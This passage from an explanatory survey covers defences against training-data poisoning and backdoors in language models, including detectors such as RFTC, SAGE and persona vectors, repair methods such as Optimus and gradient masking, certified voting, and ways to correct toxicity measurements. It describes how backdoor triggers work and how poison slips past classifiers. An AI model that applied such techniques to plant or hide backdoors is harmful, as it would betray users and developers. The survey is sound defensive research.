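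A single edit was nearly useless. It caught all 33 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, but it flagged about 940 examples in total. Its precision was 3.5%, compared with 3.3% for flagging everything. Li then used six edits of three types, such as adding "not", swapping words for their opposites and reordering clauses. One method flags examples whose influence varies most between edits, and another flags examples that look suspicious under several types of edit.

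| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One edit | 100% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Variation between edits | 100% | 66% | 79.5% |
| Agreement between types of edit | 91% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Both methods combined | 100% | 33% | 49.6% |

The table shows the same trade-off as the rules for combining detectors. Requiring agreement raised precision but missed a few poisoned examples. The combination caught those examples but also flagged many clean ones.

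The figures reported for the best result are inconsistent, though. With 91% recall and perfect precision, the agreement method would have made only three errors in 1,000, or 99.7% accuracy, but the paper reports 95.0%, or 50 errors. The variation method also seems to contradict the original idea, since it looks for influence that changes a lot, while the single-edit method looks for influence that stays the same. Li's explanation is that different edits interact with the trigger in different ways, while clean examples reverse consistently.

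Results were weaker outside sentiment classification. On maths problems, where it is less clear what the opposite of a question is, only 15 of the 100 most suspicious examples were poisoned. Removing those 100 still stopped the model from producing the attacker's phrase. Li had poisoned 1% of the roughly 7,500 problems in the dataset, so about 60 poisoned problems must have remained. That fits the earlier evidence that some backdoors need a minimum number of examples.

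Li could test only a simpler method on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, because the full method needed too much memory. The simpler method had a precision of 5.9% on data that was 5% poisoned, barely better than flagging everything. The full method is also slow. Scoring 1,000 examples for a small model took up to four hours, and at that rate 100,000 would take more than two weeks.

### Replies that repeat each other

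An attacker who wants a trigger to produce one particular sentence usually has to put that sentence in many training replies. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RFTC, a method that searches for this repetition.

An attacker might add "The moon is made of soup" to 2% of the English translations in a Chinese-English dataset. To detect this, the developer retranslates every Chinese sentence with a small model they trust. RFTC then splits each translation in the dataset into sentences and counts how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also appear in the trusted version. The sentence about soup has almost no overlap, so its example goes into a suspicious set, along with some correct translations that use different words.

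RFTC then separates the poison from the unusual but correct translations. It represents each reply by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the set, and groups similar replies. Replies that share the sentence about soup are close together, while correct translations are spread out because they are about different things. RFTC keeps the most spread-out group and removes the others.

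With this method, Chen and colleagues caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poison in their main tests on two translation datasets and one question-and-answer dataset. They report that it removed 0.0% of the clean examples. The attack's success rate fell from 80–99% to zero. Without the grouping step, comparing replies with the trusted model wrongly flagged 11% to 15% of the clean translations.

RFTC sometimes did worse when less of the data was poisoned. In a sample of 10,000 translations with 1% poison and rare words as triggers, it caught only 65.4% of the poisoned examples. It also removed examples from clean data, because it treats every group but one as poisoned. It removed 9.4% of the clean questions and answers, 4.7% of one clean translation dataset and 0.04% of the other.

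The method suits translation because most correct versions of a sentence share some wording. A request for career advice has many good answers, so an unpoisoned one may have little in common with the trusted model's. An attacker can also vary the wording. Articles that praise one brand of tea in a hundred different ways would probably not form a tight group, even though they all teach the model the same preference. The trusted model can itself contain a backdoor, as long as it's a different one. RFTC worked just as well when the researchers tested this.

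### Patterns in gradients

Poisoned examples can also stand out as a group in their gradients. GraCeFul, a method by Wu and colleagues that Chen and colleagues tested for comparison, takes each example's gradients for the last layer of the model, which turns the model's internal state into words. It converts these gradients into frequencies, much as audio software breaks a sound into low and high notes. It then sorts the examples into two groups by these frequencies and treats the smaller group as poison. GradSentry, a detector from 2026, also uses gradient spectra.

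The comparison used rare words, a combination of interjections, and a particular sentence structure as triggers. The table gives the recall of both methods on one translation dataset and on the questions and answers.

| Trigger | RFTC, translation | GraCeFul, translation | RFTC, questions | GraCeFul, questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare words | 98.0% | 49.3% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Combination of interjections | 98.1% | 34.0% | 95.9% | 66.7% |
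| Sentence structure | 97.6% | 97.6% | 98.2% | 100% |

GraCeFul also removed 2.3% to 4.0% of the clean translations and 17% to 21% of the clean questions. Chen and colleagues blame its sensitivity to noise and its assumption that the data contains only one trigger. They were comparing it with their own method, RFTC, on attacks that insert the kind of repeated output RFTC looks for. A gradient-based method like GraCeFul might do better against poison that varies in wording but affects the model consistently, which these attacks didn't include.

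### Directions inside a model

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. They average the activations for texts that show the trait, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The projection of a new text's activations h(x) onto this direction measures how strongly the text points toward the trait:

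score(x) = h(x) · v / |v|

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using such directions, which they call persona vectors, to screen training data. A developer who worries about flattery can calculate a flattery direction and inspect the examples that score highest on it. Averaging the scores over a whole dataset might also reveal a shift too small to notice in any one example.

Coalson and colleagues provide some evidence that these directions affect a model's behaviour. They calculated a toxicity direction from 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts. Moving an ordinary model's activations along this direction, from strongly negative to strongly positive, raised the model's measured toxicity from 0.47 to 0.69. In a model trained with IF-Guide, adding a direction calculated in the same way had no effect, but subtracting it raised toxicity to the maximum of 1.0. A developer should therefore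 recalculate the direction for each model and check what it does before using it as a filter.

The experiment changed what models wrote but did not screen training data, so it doesn't show how much poison such a filter would catch. The developer also has to think of the right trait. A flattery direction would probably not find the "seven teapots" backdoor, and someone who already knew about that backdoor could find it with a simple text search.

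### Twenty-two verified examples

Sometimes a developer finds a few poisoned examples by hand, perhaps after a user complaint. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use them to look for others like them. Their method compares each training image with a small set of images that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. The score is an average in which more similar images count for more:

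score(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) · g(j) / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

Both sums run over the verified images j. The label g(j) is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sim(x, j) measures similarity from −1 to 1, and τ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

In the main tests, the verified set had 20 clean images, two from each of ten classes, and two poisoned ones. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 9%. With τ = 10, an image would have to be about 0.23 more similar to the poisoned images than to the clean ones to score 0.5. The method measures similarity with a separate model trained on other images. It doesn't train anything on the 22 verified images, which would be too few.

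On a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned ones, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. For one attack, another defence called EPIC reached the same 5% but removed about 20,000 images. SAGE was weaker on a dataset with 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images. It was also weaker against four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more.

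SAGE wrongly removed around 200 clean images when its verified clean set contained two images from each class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when that set was selected at random. A developer building such a set for text would probably need clean examples of every common topic and dialect, or the method might mistake unfamiliar writing for poison.

Finding those first poisoned examples may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of images poisoned with small changes that left the labels correct. SAGE assumes that nobody has mistakenly verified a poisoned image as clean. The researchers didn't test what happens when that assumption is wrong, or when attackers deliberately make their poisoned examples different from one another. Extending the method to text would require a new way to measure similarity, and texts that teach the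 same false fact can be worded very differently.

### High loss is a poor guide

Wan and colleagues suggested a much simpler filter, which removes the training examples with the highest loss after some training. They expected a model to learn its normal task faster than the poison, so poisoned examples would stay hard to predict for longer.

Looking for poison among the examples with the highest loss has failed in at least two tests. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) removed the 50% of examples with the highest loss, but this eliminated only 48% of the poison, about as much as removing half the data at random would have. Li found no poison among the 1,000 examples with the highest loss, although about 2% of the dataset was poisoned and a random 1,000 would have contained around 20 poisoned examples.

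Poison is often easy to predict, so it has a low loss. If hundreds of replies end with the same sentence, a model soon learns it. Difficult clean examples, such as rare languages or advanced mathematics, can keep a high loss for much longer. A filter that removes high-loss examples may therefore damage the model without making it safer.

### What each method needs instead

All of these methods need some outside knowledge. Instead of a general definition of harmful content, they rely on other things the developer has to supply or assume, so the choice of method depends on what the developer has. A company with translation data and a translation model it trusts could start with RFTC. A company whose chatbot has already shown a particular bad behaviour could use the chatbot's replies as a target set for data attribution.

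Combining methods with different requirements is also more promising than combining two toxicity classifiers trained on the same comments, but a developer would still have to measure how often the methods make the same errors.

| Method | Sign of poison | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | Several unusual relationships between images and text | A trusted image-and-text model, and a pattern shared by the poisoned examples |
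| DABUF | Gradients similar to those of known bad examples | A named behaviour and a reference set, which for jailbreaks began with Llama Guard |
| IF-Guide | More influence on toxic text than on harmless text | A named behaviour and a reference set labelled by Detoxify |
| Influence under edits | Abnormal reaction when a test's meaning changes | Test examples whose meaning someone can reverse |
| RFTC | Replies that differ from a trusted model's but resemble each other | A trusted model, repeated outputs and fairly predictable answers |
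| GraCeFul | A small, separate group of gradients | Poison with a consistent effect, ideally from one trigger |
| Persona vectors | Activations that point toward a trait | A named behaviour and texts that show it |
| SAGE | Similarity to confirmed poison | A small reference set with correct labels, and a trusted model to measure similarity |
| Loss-based filtering | Examples that stay hard to predict | Poison that is harder to learn than clean data, which was false in both tests |

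## Can training be made to tolerate a classifier's mistakes?

Every detector described so far misses some poison, but a developer can change the training so that the missed examples do less damage. Wang and Luan (2026) survey older methods of this kind in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. Many of these methods give less weight to examples with a high loss. Wang and Luan judge most training-time defences largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal. Several newer methods use the examples a classifier flags to limit the effect of those it misses.

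### Tagging as an early attempt

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) tested labelling toxic text instead of deleting it. The researchers used Perspective to score chunks of training text for toxicity. Their INST method put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" in front of 90% of the chunks that scored 0.5 or more, and a matching "non-toxic" sentence in front of 90% of those that scored below 0.1. A variant called MEDA added a number instead of a sentence. To get polite text from the finished model, a developer puts the non-toxic label in front of the prompt.

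In models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, INST reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 by an average of 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. Most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt had no label. Perspective also scored the results, so they may overstate the benefit.

Tagging tolerates false positives better than misses. A veiled insult that scores 0.05 will probably get a non-toxic label, and the model may learn to produce veiled insults when someone asks for non-toxic text.

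### How Optimus works

Optimus, which Cheruvu and colleagues first released in 2025 as TuneShield, uses the flagged examples to teach a chatbot what it should have said. It has four steps:

1. A toxicity classifier flags conversations in the fine-tuning data. Any classifier will do.
2. A safe synthetic reply replaces each flagged reply, while the rest of the conversation stays. The researchers call these replacements healing data.
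3. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired dataset.
4. A second round of training teaches the chatbot to prefer each safe reply to the flagged one it replaced.

Suppose the classifier flags the exchange in which the user writes that she has stopped eating and the chatbot replies, "Sounds like a relaxing week!" Optimus can replace that reply with a canned sentence in which the chatbot thanks the user for sharing and admits it doesn't know what to say. Alternatively, it can use a tailored reply from LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, which the researchers prompt to be empathetic and considerate.

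The fourth step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. It adjusts the chatbot to maximise the average, over all pairs, of

log σ( β · log[π(h|x) / π₀(h|x)] − β · log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

Here x is the conversation so far, h is the healed reply and b is the flagged one. π(h|x) is the probability that the chatbot being trained gives the reply h, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from the end of step 3. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become since then. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

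At the start the chatbot and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ is 0.5. Suppose training makes the healed reply twice as likely and the flagged reply a tenth as likely. With β = 0.3, the value the researchers used, σ rises to about 0.71:

0.3 × (ln 2 + ln 10) ≈ 0.90, and σ(0.90) ≈ 0.71

As σ approaches 1, the pair has less effect on training, so training focuses mostly on pairs the chatbot still gets wrong. With a lower β, the chatbot has to move further from its copy to reach the same σ. This usually removes more toxicity, but it can also damage ordinary conversation.

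### Why the flagged examples may be enough

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 replies that make light of a user's distress, and the classifier catches 300 of them. A filter deletes the 300, but the other 700 still teach the chatbot to be callous. Optimus also trains on those 700 in step 3, but in step 4 it makes the 300 caught replies less likely. The chatbot probably uses many of the same parameters to produce all 1,000, so step 4 should make it less callous in general.

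Cheruvu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that DPO teaches the chatbot a general preference rather than just making it memorise pairs. They cite earlier work in which preference-trained models did better on unfamiliar data, but they didn't look inside the model to confirm their explanation. If they are right, the method should work well when the examples the classifier catches resemble those it misses, and badly when it misses nearly all examples of one kind.

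### Results for LLaMA-2

The researchers tested Optimus on the same poisoned datasets they used to test their filters. The table shows the LLaMA-2 chatbot's response toxicity rate on toxic prompts after steps 1 to 3 (healing only) and after all four steps.

| Classifier and type of healed reply | Offensive, healing only | Offensive, all steps | Specialised, healing only | Specialised, all steps |
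|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No poison, no defence | 8.8% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Poison, no defence | 50.8% | 50.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, canned | 0.9% | 0.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, tailored | 7.1% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's service, canned | 7.3% | 2.8% | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI's service, tailored | 27.5% | 15.4% | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| Perspective, canned | 1.9% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 8.2% |
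| Perspective, tailored | 14.9% | 6.2% | 16.9% | 7.7% |

With Perspective on the specialised data, toxicity fell from 59.6% to 7.7% or 8.2%, although Perspective caught only 56% of such exchanges. Filtering with Perspective lowered it only to 51.7%. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the full method brought toxicity below that of a chatbot trained without poisoned data.

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the healing data. When Cheruvu and colleagues left it out and went straight from fine-tuning to preference training, 30.9% of replies were toxic, compared with 3.2% for the full method with the same LLaMA-2-Chat classifier. Healing alone brought toxicity below the unpoisoned level for the smaller BART and BlenderBot chatbots, so the researchers concentrated on LLaMA-2 when they tested all four steps.

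The unpoisoned chatbot is a fairly easy standard to beat, because nobody had taught it how to answer toxic prompts. Optimus also reduced toxicity when the data contained no poison, to 6.7% on the offensive prompts and 6.4% on the specialised ones. Some of the improvement therefore comes from extra safety training, in addition to the repair. The test also unfairly favours canned replies. They gave lower toxicity in five of the six comparisons, but giving everyone in distress the same vague answer doesn't help them much.

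### Cost in quality and computing time

Perplexity on harmless conversations rose with both poisoning and Optimus. With the specialised data, it was 5.46 for the unpoisoned chatbot, 5.83 for the poisoned one without any defence, and 6.00 to 6.27 after Optimus. With the offensive data, the corresponding figures were 4.27, 5.31 and 5.84 to 6.22. That is a total increase of as much as 46%, more than half of which was present without any defence. An automatic measure of how well replies fit the conversation hardly changed.

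The researchers timed the method on 22,000 exchanges with two high-end processors. Classifying the data took 0.38 hours, writing 2,200 tailored replies took 1.25 hours, and the two rounds of training took 2.49 hours. The total of 4.12 hours is about 3.4 times the 1.22 hours ordinary fine-tuning took, but is manageable for a dataset of this size.

The researchers also varied β, using Perspective and tailored replies on the specialised data. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced toxicity from 10.9% to 7.5% and raised perplexity from 5.86 to 6.05. However, the 10.9% result came from the same settings that the paper lists for its main experiment, where toxicity was 7.7%. Differences of about three percentage points may therefore just be variation between runs.

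### How much bias can Optimus tolerate?

Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that Optimus can tolerate extreme bias in a classifier. They tested this by making the classifier miss most examples of one kind of specialised toxicity while leaving its recall on the other two kinds unchanged. The table gives the chatbot's toxicity on all toxic prompts combined. Without poison, it was 13.1%.

| Recall on the chosen kind | Biased opinions | Ignored risks | Agreement with toxic remarks |
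|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 46.0% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 8.3% | 37.6% |
| 35% | 12.9% | 9.6% | 28.7% |
| 45% | 10.4% | 8.2% | 28.3% |

The conclusion holds reasonably well for biased opinions and ignored risks, but not for agreement with toxic remarks, the largest of the three kinds. Even when the classifier caught 45% of these replies, the chatbot was more than twice as toxic as one trained without poisoned data.

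The overall rates can also hide a high failure rate on one kind of prompt. Other figures in the paper imply that about 44% of the test prompts invited agreement with a toxic remark and about 27% tested for ignored risks. At an overall rate of 46%, the chatbot must have given toxic replies to other kinds of prompts too, even if it agreed with every toxic remark. At 9.8%, it could have ignored the risk in as many as 36% of the prompts that tested for this.

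Replies that agree with toxic remarks are the largest kind, but their number explains only part of the toxicity they caused. By a similar calculation, a classifier with 15% recall would miss roughly 790 of them, compared with 530 replies that ignore a risk. The first group is about 50% larger, but the resulting toxicity was nearly five times as high. Agreeing with a user may simply be easy to learn.

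Optimus did better when the classifier's recall fell more broadly. In one test, the attacker added to each poisoned example a 150-token string optimised to fool the LLaMA-2-Chat classifier. This more than halved the classifier's recall, yet the full method left a toxicity rate of only 7.9%. The classifier had probably still caught some examples of every kind.

The method also depends on the model that writes the healing data. Another attack caused that model to write toxic replies for 10.5% of the poisoned conversations. The defence still reduced toxicity from 50.1% to 17.3%, but not to the unpoisoned level.

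All of these experiments used LLaMA-2 or older models and measured toxicity. Optimus can handle a backdoor that makes a model produce insults. In a small chatbot that kept learning from its users, it cut the share of toxic replies to the trigger from 62.2% to 0.04%. But Optimus would have nothing to replace and no pair to learn from in the case of the polite article that gives the wrong dose of a drug. The same four steps might work with a fact-checker in place of the classifier, but someone would have to supply the correct dose.

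### Weighting each part of a reply

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, proposed a method called StarDSS that relies more heavily on its classifier. A guard model scores each reply again and again as it grows, for instance after every five tokens. If s is the probability that the reply is safe so far, the training loss for the latest tokens is

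s · (ordinary loss) + (1 − s) · λ · (distance from the original model)

When s is near 1, the model learns the text as usual. When s is near 0, training keeps the model close to its original, safety-trained behaviour, with a strength set by λ. If a reply begins with a refusal and then explains how to break into a database, the model learns mainly from the refusal.

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how harmful the new model can become:

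harm(new model) ≤ harm(original model) + √(2ε) + δ

Here ε measures how far the new model's replies drift from the original model's, and δ is the guard model's worst-case miss rate. The proof accounts for the guard's mistakes, but they still weaken its guarantee. If the guard can miss 30% of harmful text, the limit allows harm to rise by at least 30 percentage points even when ε is zero.

StarDSS was less sensitive to a weaker guard than ordinary filtering in experiments that fine-tuned a small Llama model on entirely harmful data. Switching from a guard that missed 3% of the data to one that missed 18% reduced the share of safe replies by 22.9 percentage points with ordinary filtering, but by only 3.8 with StarDSS.

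StarDSS did much worse when Cheruvu and colleagues ran it on their specialised data. It left toxicity at 54.3%, hardly better than the 59.6% without any defence. They blame the guard model for scoring the toxic parts badly, which is plausible, because a guard trained to catch dangerous requests may score a careless answer to someone in distress as safe. But one training run also failed to converge, and perplexity reached about 229, compared with about 6 for Optimus. The comparison is good evidence that StarDSS can fail on unfamiliar text with its recommended settings, but it doesn't show how much of the failure came from the guard.

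### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let a model learn from flagged text but store what it learns in a part they can delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small share of the parameters in every layer for this. A classifier sorts the training data into three groups, which the method treats differently.

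| Classifier's verdict | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Flagged | The text changes only the reserved parameters |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | The text can change the whole model |
| Confidently clean | The model trains with its reserved parameters switched off |

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The model can work without them because it trained on clean text with those parameters switched off.

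A dangerous document that the classifier misses usually goes into the unlabelled group, so training on it can change the rest of the model. But once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in the dangerous subject, the model uses them to process the document. The researchers measured the gradients that unlabelled text of both kinds produced in a trained model, and found that text on the unwanted subject would mostly change the reserved parameters, while other text would mostly change the rest.

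In their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for dangerous knowledge. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When they left out 20% of the labels, 144 million tokens of Spanish went through ordinary training. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

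965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With a filter, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect on the model. The leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as the researchers had labelled at least 60% of the Spanish text, and it shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, the method would be safer in larger models, whereas the 250-document study suggests that a filter has to become more accurate as models are trained on more data.

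The researchers also flagged some of the English as Spanish. Across most combinations of misses and false positives, masking removed more Spanish than filtering did, but the English was usually slightly worse. With perfect recall, filtering removed Spanish just as well as masking.

A second test used real labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier. A narrow filter deleted only articles labelled as biology, and a broad filter also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The researchers compared the methods by working out how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same level in each subject.

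| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Broad filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter did. Both filters improved general knowledge because they left more training time for other subjects. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens after masking or broad filtering, 85 million after narrow filtering, and 13 million after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a trained model.

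These models are very small, and Spanish and biology are much larger subjects than a weapons recipe or a backdoor. The researchers measured prediction loss and didn't test what the models could do. They also left labels out roughly at random, whereas an attacker would try to write poison that gets past the classifier every time. If the classifier flags none of the "seven teapots" examples, nothing in training pushes the reserved parameters to specialise in them.

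### Letting many models vote

Partition-and-vote training needs no detector. Levine and Feizi (*Deep Partition Aggregation*, 2020) assign each training example to one of k groups using a fixed rule that depends only on the example's content. They train a separate model on each group and have the models vote on every answer. An added poisoned example enters only one group, so it can change at most one model's vote on each answer.

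Suppose 100 models classify a review, and 71 vote "positive", 20 "negative" and 9 "neutral". Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from "positive" to "negative", which narrows the gap by two. The result therefore withstands

(71 − 20) / 2 = 25.5, rounded down to 25 poisoned examples

After 25 such changes, "positive" still wins, 46 votes to 45, but a 26th could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different group. The result therefore withstands only 12 altered examples.

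The guarantee holds however harmless the poisoned data looks, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors that an attacker can create only by poisoning training data.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, 1,200 models voting together were 95.9% accurate, and at least half of their answers could withstand 448 added or removed examples. Digits are easy to recognise, but on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, 50 models were only 70.2% accurate, and half of their answers could withstand nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and half of the answers could withstand only five changes, because models with so little data often disagreed.

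Later work improved the guarantee somewhat by using each example to train several models (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022). But a large improvement may be impossible. If the conjecture proposed in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that its models learn as much as possible from little data.

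### Why voting is hard to use for chatbots

Training k models on separate groups of data can protect an answer against at most k/2 poisoned examples, so protecting against 250 takes at least 500 models. If a developer split the 550 billion tokens used to train the *Deep Ignorance* models into 500 groups, each model would train on 1.1 billion tokens. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to produce each token of a reply.

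Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that, in text generation, the guarantee for one word assumes that all the words before it stay the same. If poisoned data changes an early word, the votes on every later word may change too. The original guarantee also treats any change as a failure, even a harmless rewording.

They therefore calculate how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful word. Suppose 100 models complete the sentence "Take ... tablets", and 61 vote for "two", 30 for "one" and 8 for "twenty". To make "one" win, an attacker has to move 16 votes from "two", for a result of 46 to 45. To make "twenty" win, the attacker has to move 27, for a result of 35 to 34. So producing the dangerous answer is harder than just changing the answer, and the developer can measure the difference.

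In their experiments, Ghitu and Wicker guaranteed that poison would not change the first eight tokens of some replies from models trained on human preferences. They also protected an AI agent's choice of tools against changes to as much as 0.5% of the training data. Voting cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Running so many models is still slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model speeds this up but weakens the guarantees.

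Voting also doesn't work when a large share of the dataset is poisoned. The offensive dataset in the Optimus experiments contained 12,000 toxic conversations out of 40,000. To withstand all 12,000, a developer would need at least 24,000 models, each trained on one or two conversations. Voting is better suited to a few thousand fine-tuning examples from many contributors, where an attacker may have added a couple of dozen that no classifier would recognise.

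## How can a developer tell whether a defence worked?

When Cheruvu and colleagues filtered offensive conversations out of a LLaMA-2 chatbot's training data, the share of toxic replies fell from 50.8% to 28.2%. Both figures come from another classifier, a BERT-type model that the researchers trained to recognise toxic replies. On validation data, it had a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 59.9%, so it missed about two in five toxic replies. The researchers had tuned it to avoid false alarms, and they acknowledge that it may underestimate toxicity.

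### Correcting the measured rate

Out of 1,000 replies, the evaluator flagged 282. At a precision of 91.3%, about 257 of those were toxic. If these were only 59.9% of all the toxic replies, there were about 430 in total:

true rate ≈ measured rate × precision ÷ recall = 28.2% × 0.913 ÷ 0.599 ≈ 43%

The weak point of this formula is precision, which depends on how common toxic replies are. They made up a fifth of the validation data but probably a larger share of this chatbot's replies. The false positive rate doesn't depend on that share. The validation set had 1,500 toxic and 6,000 harmless examples, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.4%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978 that uses this rate:

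true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The table applies both formulas to the LLaMA-2 chatbot's replies to offensive prompts.

| Training data | Measured | Corrected with precision | Corrected with false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No poison | 8.8% | 13% | 13% |
| Poison, no filter | 50.8% | 77% | 84% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat as filter | 28.2% | 43% | 46% |
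| Perspective as filter | 29.0% | 44% | 47% |

Both corrections assume that the evaluator has the same error rates on the chatbot's replies as on the validation data. Other results in the same study show that this can't always be true. A separate evaluator for specialised toxicity had a recall of 59.7%, so it should flag only about 60% of a chatbot's replies even if all of them were toxic. Yet it flagged 79.8% of the replies from the BART chatbot trained on unfiltered poison. Its recall on those replies was almost certainly 80% or more, perhaps because a small chatbot repeats itself. If recall on the LLaMA-2 chatbot's offensive replies was also 80%, the corrected rate after filtering would be about 34%, not 46%.

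The false positive rate can change too. After the full Optimus method with canned replies, the measured rate on offensive prompts was 0.2%. With a false positive rate of 1.4%, harmless replies alone would have produced a higher figure, so the correction gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The evaluator probably makes fewer mistakes when many of the replies are the same polite sentence.

Developers can remedy this by having people label some of the chatbot's own replies and measuring the evaluator's errors on those. This doesn't take many labels, but the result is less precise than a figure like 28.2% suggests. Suppose people label 100 toxic and 100 harmless replies and find the same error rates as in the validation data. With 1,000 test prompts, the method that Lee and colleagues recommend would then estimate the true rate at 46%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or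 minus nine percentage points.

### When rankings survive

A developer choosing between two defences may only need to know which is better. The correction can be turned around to show what the evaluator reports:

measured rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true rate

If the error rates are the same for both defences, the one that leaves more toxicity also has the higher measured rate, even though both figures are wrong. With this evaluator, the true difference would be about 1.7 times the measured one.

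A modest change in the error rates may also be too small to explain a large difference. If the LLaMA-2-Chat filter had had no effect, the evaluator's recall would have had to fall from 60% to about 33% to produce the drop from 50.8% to 28.2%. But the gap between LLaMA-2-Chat and Perspective was only 0.8 points, which a difference of less than two points in recall could explain.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a case in which two models could be ranked in the wrong order. The two language models answered exam-style questions with known answers, and a third model judged their answers. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as recall minus false positive rate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying one shared correction to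 both models on these questions could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

The same could happen with two defences if one leaves mostly open insults and the other leaves mostly careless replies to people in distress. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model being compared. A developer would then need to label replies from every chatbot in the comparison, including the one trained without a defence.

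### A test plan

In the most informative test, the developer adds known poison to data they believe to be clean, then counts how much of the poison the defence catches. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, that cleaning training data works better when poison makes up a fairly large share of it. A filter tested only on data with 30% poison may do much worse at 0.1%.

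The developer should measure both recall and the trained model's behaviour separately for each kind of poison. With Perspective and tailored replies, Optimus reduced toxicity on the specialised prompts to 7.7% overall, below the unpoisoned chatbot's 13.1%. The rate was 3.0% on prompts that invited agreement with a toxic remark and 4.2% on those that invited a biased opinion, but 19.0% on prompts from users at risk. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the high rate for users at risk. Cheruvu and colleagues don't break down the unpoisoned chatbot's rate in the same way, so their results don't show whether the defended chatbot was worse than the unpoisoned one for these users.

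Deleting data can stop an attack by accident, so it is useful to compare a filter with removing the same number of examples at random. Suppose a dataset contains 400 backdoor examples, and the backdoor fails after a filter removes 40% of the dataset. Removing a random 40% would have left about 240 backdoor examples, which may be too few for the backdoor to work. The filter's choice of examples helped only if the filter stops the attack more effectively than random removal does. Li and colleagues ran this comparison for TraceGuard and also tested it on data without poison.

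The poison-free run matters because a developer won't normally know whether a dataset contains any poison. If it doesn't, the defence removes or rewrites clean examples without preventing any poisoning. The run can also show whether part of a defence's benefit is just ordinary safety training, as it was for Optimus. The developer should also use this run to count the clean examples lost from each source and dialect, since an overall rate can hide heavy losses in a small group.

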